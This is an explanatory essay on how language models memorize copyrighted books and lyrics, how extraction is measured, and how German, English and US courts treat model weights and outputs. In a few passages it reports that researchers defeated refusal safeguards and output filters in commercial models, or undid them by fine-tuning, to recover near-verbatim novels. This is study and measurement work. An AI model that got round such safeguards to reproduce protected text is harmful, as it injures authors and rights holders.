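The usual test for memorization uses 100 tokens of text from the training data. Researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and the model has to produce the other 50, called the suffix, which is about 37 words. Getting a model to output training text this way is called extraction. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the researchers check whether its output matches the suffix exactly.

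That gives a yes or a no. But models in ordinary use often choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the suffix on one try and something else on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate how likely the exact suffix is. The model has to get every token right, so the probabilities multiply:

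q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token of the suffix, given everything before it. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without generating any text. If q is the probability of an exact match in one try, the chance of at least one exact match in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. Then q, the chance of producing all 50 in one try, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The chance of at least one success is slightly better than even after 135 tries and 92% after 500. If the probability is instead 0.5 per token, which would still be high at most points in a novel, q is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and an even chance takes roughly 780 trillion tries.

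Chance therefore cannot explain long matches. A capable model will often predict the next word of a book it has never seen, but a 50-token passage nearly always includes several places where the author could have written something else, and each one sharply lowers the product. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted only if q is at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token.

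The researchers tested that cut-off on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of about 62,000 passages in one 2025 novel had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, which is a trillionth of the cut-off.

### Short matches and control passages

Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorization than long ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from that data and on comparable passages outside it. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced the passages outside its training data about 24% as often as those in it. Counting every 10-token match as memorization would therefore include many false positives.

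The way a model is prompted can also make it seem to have memorized text that it has not. One published technique searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It worked with Llama 2 13B on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Success with this technique therefore does not show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

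The remedy is to run the same test on control passages that the model cannot have memorized. With N controls, the researchers calculate

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as passage s) ÷ (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 controls score as high as the suspect passage, p̂ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which makes ordinary predictability an unlikely explanation. But the controls have to resemble the suspect text, so a recent thriller would be a poor control for a Victorian novel.

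For 50-token passages from books, the probability cut-offs for identifying memorization in Llama 3.1 70B, set with controls, were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage can therefore show clear signs of memorization even though nobody could realistically get it out by repeating the prompt. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, getting the passage once would take about 30,000 years on average at a billion tries a second. Cooper and colleagues would therefore call text "extractable" only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries.

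### Which books, and which models

The current version of the 2025 study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models; an earlier version covered 50 books and 17 models. The researchers picked half of the books at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The rest, also from Books3, included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. For each book, they moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time and calculated how much of the book fell within at least one suffix whose probability was above a given threshold.

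| Model | Book | Share of book with q of at least 1% | Share with q of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
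| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. On randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B's memorization rate was about 0.6%, which fits defendants' usual argument that memorization is a rare bug. But the same model had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Given the first six tokens of *Harry Potter*, it regenerated the whole 304-page book with a 99.2% match.

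The models memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. But Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another author in the litigation. Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorization claims are a bad fit for class actions, where the members need to have suffered a common injury. That seems right, at least for a class of all authors whose books were in the training data.

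How much of a book a model memorizes depends on more than the book's fame and the model's size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size had memorized 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones. The developer's choices about data and training evidently matter, though the study could not isolate which ones.

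A low score may also mean that the test was too weak to extract much of what the model had memorized. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

### Near-verbatim copies from commercial services

Tests that require an exact match miss much of the text a model has memorized. When Llama regenerated *Harry Potter*, it used American spellings, writing "Mom" where the researchers' British edition had "Mum". An exact-match test rejects every passage containing that word, even when the passage clearly came from the book. According to Lemley and Cooper, many apparent failures to extract a passage are near-verbatim copies of it, and copyright infringement does not require an identical copy.

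Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a looser measure on commercial models. Their software finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the model's output, joins runs separated by only a few words, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left divided by the number of words in the book. The 100-word minimum makes the measure conservative, since the usual minimum is 37 words.

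In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, from four models. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Did the researchers have to defeat safeguards? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not to begin | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
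| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books in the public domain. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and failed with all four.

The table can't be used to rank the models because each figure comes from a single run, with settings that the researchers chose separately for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4%, which is still about 3,200 words, may reflect its safeguards more than how much of the text its weights store.

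### Finetuning and the argument over five-word matches

Finetuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, a reasonable task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the finetuning data.

Before finetuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. After finetuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, and some passages exceeded 460 consecutive words. Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect, while finetuning on machine-written stories had much less. Since the recovered books were not in the finetuning data, the models must have memorized the long passages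 during their original training.

The headline result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts every word of a book that falls in a matching run of at least five words, in any of 100 outputs per excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long runs as genuine but rejects this measure, for three main reasons:

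- Five words are far too few. "Two cups on the table" could turn up in almost any novel, and the outputs come to about 100 times the length of the book, so there are many chances for it to turn up.
- The summaries leak. They supply names, events and their order, and a model can put these back together into a phrase from the book without having memorized it. The study removes matches that copy five consecutive words from the prompt, but not phrases rebuilt from scattered words.
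- Nobody ran the whole procedure on books that came out after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score goes when there is nothing to remember.

Cooper also complains that the paper does not report how long the matches are. A version of the study that does report the lengths supports this complaint. When models trained on Murakami were tested on other authors, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. Matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, so the long runs made up only about 3% of a typical book.

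As a partial control for that version, the researchers compared outputs written for one book with an unrelated book. The average score was 11%, so coincidence can't explain the whole effect. This control doesn't test for leakage from the prompts, because the prompts for one book reveal nothing about the wording of another. GPT-4o finetuned on the machine-written stories still scored 19% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, so the true baseline may be well above 11%.

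The headline percentages are therefore an unreliable measure of how much of a typical book the models had memorized. The finding that finetuning can bring back suppressed text still holds, because GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and no summary could have supplied that much of the wording.

Cooper is also right that this is a poor way to pirate a novel. He estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or about $140 a book, and the user would already need a copy of the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

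### What deduplication and filters achieve

Developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated text before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. But deleting duplicate files will not remove a famous paragraph that appears in 500 different reviews.

Leaving books out of the training data works better, though not perfectly. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced none of Coates's own distinctive prose. It did reproduce parts of his book that quote the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, presumably because both are widely available online.

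Other measures leave the memorized text in the weights but try to keep it out of the answers. A developer can train the model to refuse requests for the text, or filter its output. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini on books such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, they often got an empty response with a notice that it had stopped because of "recitation". They infer that Google must keep copies of these books to check against. That is possible, but digital fingerprints of the passages might be enough.

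Refusal training greatly reduces how much memorized text users see. On the same five-word measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored as high as 92%. The instruction-trained version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and finetuning it on Murakami's work raised that to between 50% and 80%. Even with the measure's flaws, these results suggest that the training hid much of the text without removing it from the model.

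A filter on a hosted service does not cover copies of the model that people download and run themselves, and a filter that looks only for exact matches will miss a copied passage in which "Mum" has been changed to "Mom". Filters can still help a developer in court. The US Copyright Office said in 2025 that the amount copied in training may weigh less against fair use if the developer effectively limits what the model can output.

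### Does memorization prove copying?

Haviv and colleagues think that lawyers and computer scientists read too much into these experiments. They argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model may memorize a telephone number or a stock phrase, which copyright does not protect. An image model may also draw a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that appears in none of its training images, and that picture may infringe. They would instead test whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether it keeps appearing under different prompts, and whether it would have appeared without access to the original.

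All of that is sound, and little of it conflicts with the experiments. The main disagreement is over whether extraction shows that the model contains the text. Haviv and colleagues say it does not necessarily show this, because the person extracting the text has to supply so much. Researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* by typing in passages from the book, whereas a person can open any file in a PDF reader without knowing what is in it. Haviv and colleagues also compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of somebody's brain. The scan contains information about the picture, but that does not mean the brain contains a copy of it.

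Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction differs from reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. In a brain scan reconstruction, a separate system already trained on images turns a faint signal into a picture, whereas in extraction the model under test writes the text itself. The prompt affects whether the model outputs memorized text, but it cannot have put that text into the weights, and control passages are meant to rule out the prompt as the source. Lemley has represented AI developers in court, including in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, so he is unlikely to be biased toward finding that their models contain books.

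A six-token prompt cannot supply 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, so the text must come from the model. The case for treating the weights as a copy is weaker when a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹. Haviv and colleagues observe that an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key is arguably not a copy, even though it contains all the information. A passage that no realistic number of prompts will extract is in a similar position. Lemley and Cooper nearly agree, since they expect US courts to find a copy in the weights only where the work is easy to extract.

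## Whether a model's weights are themselves a copy

Suppose an insurer downloads Llama 3.1 70B to its own server and uses it only to sort customers' letters. The model can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but nobody at the insurer ever asks it to. If the weights contain a copy of the book, the insurer copied the book by downloading them. Lemley and Cooper explain that the download would be direct infringement even if the model never output a line of the text, and so would Meta's creation of the model. If the weights contain only information from which a computer can assemble the text on request, the output may infringe, but the weights probably do not.

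Even if a court found that the weights are a copy, the defendant in an American case could still plead fair use. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Claude's weights held compressed copies of the authors' books and still ruled that the training was fair use. But the authors did not allege that infringing text had reached Claude's users, so the ruling is less helpful to a developer whose model readily reproduces a novel it was trained on.

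Courts hardly considered the status of weights until November 2025, when an English and a German court gave opposite answers a week apart.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that licenses musical works, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA alleged that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple queries. OpenAI replied that its models held statistical knowledge, not particular texts, and that users caused any infringement through their prompts, as Osborne Clarke reports.

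The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The court compared the lyrics at issue with what ChatGPT produced from simple prompts and concluded that the models had memorized them. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, ChatGPT had no internet access when it produced the lyrics, so it could not have looked them up.

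The court applied section 16 of the German Copyright Act and an EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". It held that memorization is reproduction because the weights physically fix the work and people can perceive it indirectly, by prompting the model. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the EU's text and data mining exception did not help OpenAI because it covered the copies made in assembling the training data but not those in the model. GEMA won an injunction, damages and an order for information.

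In July 2026 the same chamber extended this reasoning to music. Suno, an American company, offers a model that turns short prompts into songs. GEMA gave it the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but nothing about the melodies. According to Conventus Law, the court traced the melodies to the model's weights. It reasoned that lyrics influence which notes are stressed but fit countless tunes, so if the original tune came out, it must have come from the model.

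In LG München I (2026), Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the weights held six songs, and popular songs recur often in training data. The court also found that the copy did not have to be exact. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners do not hear, and to a JPEG image, whose information is scattered through the file. The court issued an injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

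GEMA had entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court needed only one matching output per song to find reproduction. But it rejected a claim under the right of making works available at a time the user chooses, because someone who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song whenever they like.

### Photographs and Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, a photo agency, alleged that Stability AI had trained its image model, Stable Diffusion, on millions of pictures from its website. By the end of the trial in London, most of the copyright case was no longer at issue. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it dropped its claim over the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that generated them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

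The remaining claim was about importing the model. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3), an infringing copy includes an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright.

Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them involved copying its photographs, which would have infringed if done in Britain. As William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out, Getty did not argue that the model stored the photographs. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, which would include a downloaded file. But she held that using infringing copies to make something does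 not make it an infringing copy if it "never contains or stores those copies" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). She found that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

### Why the courts disagreed

The difference is not explained by the fact that one model generates text and the other generates images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from image models in 2023, and the Suno case involved sound.

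Differences in the law partly explain why the two cases came out differently. GEMA could rely on a broad right of reproduction, whereas Getty had to fit its claim into a rule about imported articles. Yet both courts asked whether the model contained the work, and Smith's reading of the statute would not have protected a model that did store a photograph.

The two cases came out differently mainly because of the evidence. GEMA produced outputs that matched its lyrics, while Getty did not allege that the model stored its images. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, presents the court's finding about the weights as based on the evidence. A photographer who got Stable Diffusion to output a near-identical copy of her picture from a short caption could bring a stronger case in London than Getty did.

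Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that GEMA's evidence consisted entirely of what ChatGPT could be induced to output, combined with assumptions about what the weights contain. This is accurate, but it is sound to infer that the weights contain the lyrics if the prompt did not supply the words, the chatbot was not searching the web and the match is too long to be a coincidence. Nobody can read lyrics directly from the weights, so a court that demanded direct evidence would make memorization almost impossible to prove.

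Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most scholars who have considered the question agree with the Munich court that memorization is reproduction. Leistner and Antoine disagree because nobody can identify a specific work within the weights. The court's JPEG comparison partly answers this objection, since nobody could pick out a face in the raw numbers of an image file either. But a JPEG opens as the same picture every time, whereas Suno's model might produce a recognizable song once in 176 attempts.

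### The appeals and *Like Company*

None of these rulings is final. OpenAI's case is under appeal, Suno could appeal too, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the Getty appeal as pending. A ruling from the EU Court of Justice would bind the German courts, but the first generative AI case to reach it, *Like Company v. Google*, may not settle the question.

Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, says that Google's Gemini chatbot infringed the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their articles. Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned, so the answer is poor evidence of memorization. Even an accurate summary would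 not show that the article was in Gemini's weights, because Gemini can also fetch web pages while it answers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarizes it. He advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. In case they disagree, he adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. He discusses the trained model in this hypothetical part, where he warns that some of his views are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The opinion does not bind the court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press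 publications in AI chatbot outputs* still lists the case as under deliberation.

Szpunar's general view of training is hard to reconcile with a remark in the Suno judgment. The Munich court said that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Hong reported for Courthouse News that when a judge at the *Like Company* hearing asked Google about the risk of memorization, its lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out. If both statements are right, no developer of a language model could rely on the exception in Germany. A judgment that followed Szpunar's reasoning on training would make the Munich position hard to maintain, but one that followed only his advice to decline the questions on training would not affect it.

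### The American definition of a copy

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines copies as "material objects" that fix a work by any method, existing or future, and from which it "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", whether or not that takes a machine. A server's disk is a material object, and weights stay on it indefinitely. It is harder to say whether a work "can be" reproduced from weights that yield it only sometimes.

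The US Copyright Office said in 2025 that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case for this view. The reasoning holds if the weights contain the work, but that is the disputed point.

American courts have not decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work the model has memorized. Courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work recasts or adapts an earlier one, as a film adapts a novel. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed such a claim by visual artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), and in *Kadrey* Judge Chhabria called the theory "nonsensical".

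Those rulings do not decide a claim about one memorized book. Calling Llama an adaptation of *Sandman Slim* makes little sense because the model retained almost nothing of that novel, but this reasoning does not defeat a claim over a memorized book such as *Harry Potter*. In 2024 the *Andersen* judge let the artists proceed with an amended complaint alleging that the model contained their works in mathematical form, which they still have to prove.

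Two older cases suggest how a court might treat outputs that vary. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the seller of an imitation arcade game argued that the original's display was not fixed, because it changed with each player's moves. The Second Circuit disagreed, because much of the display was the same every time. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that a wildflower garden was not fixed, because it kept growing and changing. A novel that a model outputs at every attempt resembles the arcade game's display. A page that appears once in ten thousand attempts is much less constant, although the weights, unlike the garden, stay the same between attempts.

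### One try or ten thousand

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a functional approach, in which whether a model counts as containing a given book depends on how easy the book is to extract. The answer would therefore differ from book to book within the same model.

If a model outputs a whole novel on the first try from a prompt of a few words, its weights work much like an ordinary digital file, and a court would probably find that they are a copy. At the opposite extreme, a model might output a given 37-word passage only once in 10,000 tries. That may still be good evidence of memorization, but extracting the passage is hardly straightforward, because someone would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

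A 100,000-word novel has about 2,700 such passages. If the model produced each one once in 10,000 tries, recovering them all would take about 27 million tries on average. A computer could do that, but the user would need the novel to tell the right outputs from the wrong ones, so the model would be useless as a copy to anyone without the book.

Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann gave a broader account in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025). They count a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means, and they treat a model as a copy of whatever it has memorized. On their account, training creates the copy before anyone extracts the work from the model.

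| Approach | Book extracted in one try | Passages that each appear once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Lemley and Cooper's prediction for US courts | Copy | Probably not a copy |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Copy | Copy, if together they are a substantial part of the work |
| Munich court | Copy | Probably a copy, since one match in up to 176 was enough |
| English court | Undecided | Undecided |

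The broader account better describes what training does to a model, because the contents of the weights do not depend on a user's skill at prompting. But the functional test is a better reading of section 101, which requires that people be able to perceive or reproduce the work from the object. A passage that nobody could realistically obtain does not fit that wording well.

Lemley and Cooper nonetheless call the likely result "unsatisfying as a policy matter" and suggest changes to the law. They say the answer will affect open-source business models, licensing and efforts to limit infringing output. One difficulty is that, as their own research shows, new methods keep extracting text that earlier ones missed. If a copy exists only when extraction is straightforward, a lawful file could become an infringing copy without any change to its contents, because somebody published a better technique.

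The test also leaves the effect of safeguards unclear. A developer that hosts its model behind a good filter could argue that its customers cannot easily extract anything. A plaintiff would reply that the copy is on the developer's disk, where the filter does not stop the developer's engineers from extracting the text. If courts accept that reply, filtering will reduce infringing outputs but will not affect whether the weights count as a copy.

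### Hosting and downloading open weights

If a model's weights are a copy of the books it has memorized, an insurer that downloaded Llama reproduced every one of those books. Each backup and each transfer to another server would be a further reproduction. Each use might be one too, because the Ninth Circuit held in *MAI v. Peak* (1993) that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy of it. Not knowing that the model had memorized the books would be no defence to infringement. The insurer would have a respectable fair use argument, since it uses the model to sort letters and has no interest in the books, but no court has ruled on that argument.

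A company that sends its letters to a hosted model avoids this risk because it makes no copy of the weights. The risk is greater for a developer that publishes its weights, since it distributes copies to the public.

US law shields a website that stores files for its users if, among other conditions, it promptly removes infringing material after a valid notice. A site that hosts other people's models could not remove one novel from a model's weights, so it would have to take down the whole model. Some plaintiffs ask courts to order the destruction of models for the same reason.

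In Germany, the Munich rulings already expose these businesses to liability. Suno trained its model in the United States, but the court found a reproduction in Germany because the weights were on servers there. By the same reasoning, a German company that downloads a model containing a GEMA song reproduces the song, even if it never generates music. The court also held that Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering a model from which people could retrieve them, whether or not anyone did. Because the model and its outputs were Suno's own content, the court denied Suno the protection that EU law gives hosts. A website that only stores models uploaded by others has a better claim to that protection.

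If weights are not a copy, downloading or hosting them does not infringe the copyright in the books used for training, and liability depends on what the model outputs. Under the functional test, a downloader would need to know which of those books are easy to extract. It can test for well-known novels and songs, but not for every work, and a failed attempt does not prove that a better prompt would also fail.

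## Who answers for an infringing output

If a chatbot outputs a living poet's poem, that output is a copy of the poem, whether or not the model's weights are also a copy. The developer that trained the model, the deployer that ran it, or the user who typed the prompt may have made the copy. Most American rulings on this question are preliminary, but a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 has changed which claims copyright owners bring.

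### When an output is similar enough

The copyright owner has to prove that the output derives from the work and takes a substantial amount of its protected expression. The usual evidence of derivation is similarity plus access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work. If two texts are so alike that coincidence is implausible, a court may infer access from the likeness alone.

Lemley and Cooper describe the different tests courts use for the second point. The Ninth Circuit first compares the works objectively and then asks how an ordinary observer would respond to them. The Second Circuit, using a test from a 1946 case about popular songs, asks whether the defendant took too much of what pleases lay listeners.

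An output does not infringe copyright merely because it shares facts or ideas with an earlier work. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bridge closed on Tuesday because an inspector found a cracked beam. A chatbot may report that news in its own words, but it probably infringes if it repeats the article's first three paragraphs. In April 2025 Judge Stein, who is hearing the combined suits against OpenAI, dismissed claims that ChatGPT's summaries were unlawful abridgments of news articles, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports.

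Later that year he let novelists pursue a claim based on plot summaries, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). One example was ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The two rulings are consistent because novelists invent events rather than discovering them as reporters do, so a detailed summary of a novel can copy characters and scenes that are the author's own expression.

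### Can a trained model create independently?

Independent creation defeats a copyright claim, but George Harrison's case, *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), shows how hard it is to prove once the defendant has had access to the earlier work. The Chiffons' "He's So Fine" was a hit in Britain and the United States in 1963. It repeats one musical phrase four times and then a second phrase four times. Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" repeats the first phrase four times and the second three times, with the same grace note in the same place.

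Harrison testified that the song grew out of improvising with other musicians. Judge Richard Owen did not think the copying was deliberate, but he still found infringement. He concluded that Harrison's subconscious knew the combination of sounds would work because it had already worked in a song Harrison did not consciously remember. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1983.

A developer whose model trained on a song is in a worse position than Harrison. Nobody could say when Harrison had last heard "He's So Fine", but the developer's own software processed the song during training. If the model then prints the lyrics, the developer cannot plausibly claim independent creation.

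A developer that admits training on a work can still dispute whether a particular similarity was copied from it. Thousands of love songs contain "I can't live without you", and a model may have learned the line from any of them. A novel and an output may also resemble each other because both retell the same fairy tale.

Independent creation is a viable defence if the work was not in the training data. A model that finished training in January cannot have copied a poem first published in June, unless the text reached it another way, such as through a search tool or the user's prompt. An older work that was not itself in the training data may still have reached the model through reviews and fan sites that quote it, and copying from those quotations counts as copying the work. For the same reason, a user who takes lyrics from a model that learned them from a song cannot claim to have written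 them independently, even if the user has never heard of the song.

### Volition, or who caused the copying

A direct infringer need not intend to infringe, but its own conduct must have caused the copying. Courts call this requirement volitional conduct. The National Law Review traces it to *Netcom* (1995), in which an internet provider's system automatically stored a subscriber's infringing messages. The judge required "some element of volition or causation" and found none in the automatic storage.

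The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC* (2008). The cable company Cablevision planned a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers. A customer would choose a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's machines would copy it. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the copy, much as someone using a shop's photocopier does. It distinguished asking an employee to copy something from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

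A chatbot also responds to users' commands automatically, but it does more than record what they select. The Second Circuit observed that Cablevision had more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it chose the programmes, than over its recording service. A chatbot developer's level of control is somewhere between these. The developer chooses the training data, but it chooses billions of pages, and nobody at the company decided to offer customers a particular poem.

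The AI search company Perplexity has made volition its main defence to output claims. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports its argument that infringing answers result from users' queries, not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". The newspapers reply that Perplexity cannot blame users for the outputs of a system it built, according to Law360's case page, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Perplexity has raised the same defence against Encyclopaedia Britannica and CNN, and the motions appear to still be pending.

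The newspapers have the better argument when a user asks a general question and Perplexity's system finds an article and reproduces it, because the system chooses the article, whereas Cablevision's customer chose the programme. Perplexity's argument is more persuasive when a user names an article and asks for it word for word.

The law scholar Michael Goodyear proposed in 2024 that courts use volition to decide whether the user or the developer is the infringer. A user who sets out to obtain infringing text would be an infringer, as would a developer that offers a system almost guaranteed to infringe. Goodyear thinks that in most other cases neither caused the infringement, because the model determined the wording. Courts would then treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person and the direct infringer.

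Under this proposal, developers and users would be liable only for their own fault. A developer that learned of a specific infringing output would have to prevent similar ones, which Goodyear calls a notice-and-revision test. The proposal would spare a careful developer liability for outputs it could not foresee. But it is doubtful that neither the developer nor the user caused those outputs. A developer that trained its model on a poem and runs the model for customers did much more to cause a copy of the poem than Cablevision did to cause the copies in its case.

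### Three prompts

Suppose a developer hosts a model that has memorized a poem, and the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for the full text. Such safeguards do not always work.

**The user asks for the poem by title, and the model prints it.** The user chose the work and ordered the copy, as Cablevision's customers did, and is a direct infringer unless the use is fair. The developer will argue that its system only carried out the user's command. The poet will respond that Cablevision's customers recorded a broadcast, whereas this user could get the poem from the model only because the developer had trained the model on it. An American court could reasonably hold both the user and the developer liable. In the GEMA case, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT produced from simple prompts.

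A greeting-card company asks a model for eight lines about autumn and receives a poet's copyrighted lines. Nobody at the company chose that wording or knew where it came from, so under the volition requirement the developer probably made the copy on the screen. But if the company prints 5,000 cards, it makes those 5,000 copies itself, and not knowing the source of the lines is no defence to infringement.

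**A user supplies the opening lines of a poem and tries hundreds of disguised requests until the model continues it.** The user plainly caused this copy, and the developer did what it could to prevent it. Volition gives the developer its best defence here, although the poet can still argue that the developer should not have trained the model on the poem.

In litigation, the copyright owner's own expert is often the one who defeats the model's safeguards. This shows what the model can produce, but not that any customer has infringed. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that a California judge dismissed music publishers' secondary liability claims against Anthropic in 2025, with leave to amend, because the publishers alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics.

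If the user runs downloaded weights, the user's own computer makes the copy in all three examples, and the developer is much less likely to be a direct infringer. Liability is less clear for a deployer that puts someone else's hosted model behind its own website, because it neither trained the model nor wrote the prompt. The Guangzhou Internet Court in China held such a business liable in 2024 for pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court did not order the business to remove Ultraman from the training data, because another company had trained the model.

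### *Cox v. Sony*

If the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still try to hold the developer liable for contributing to it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) made this much harder.

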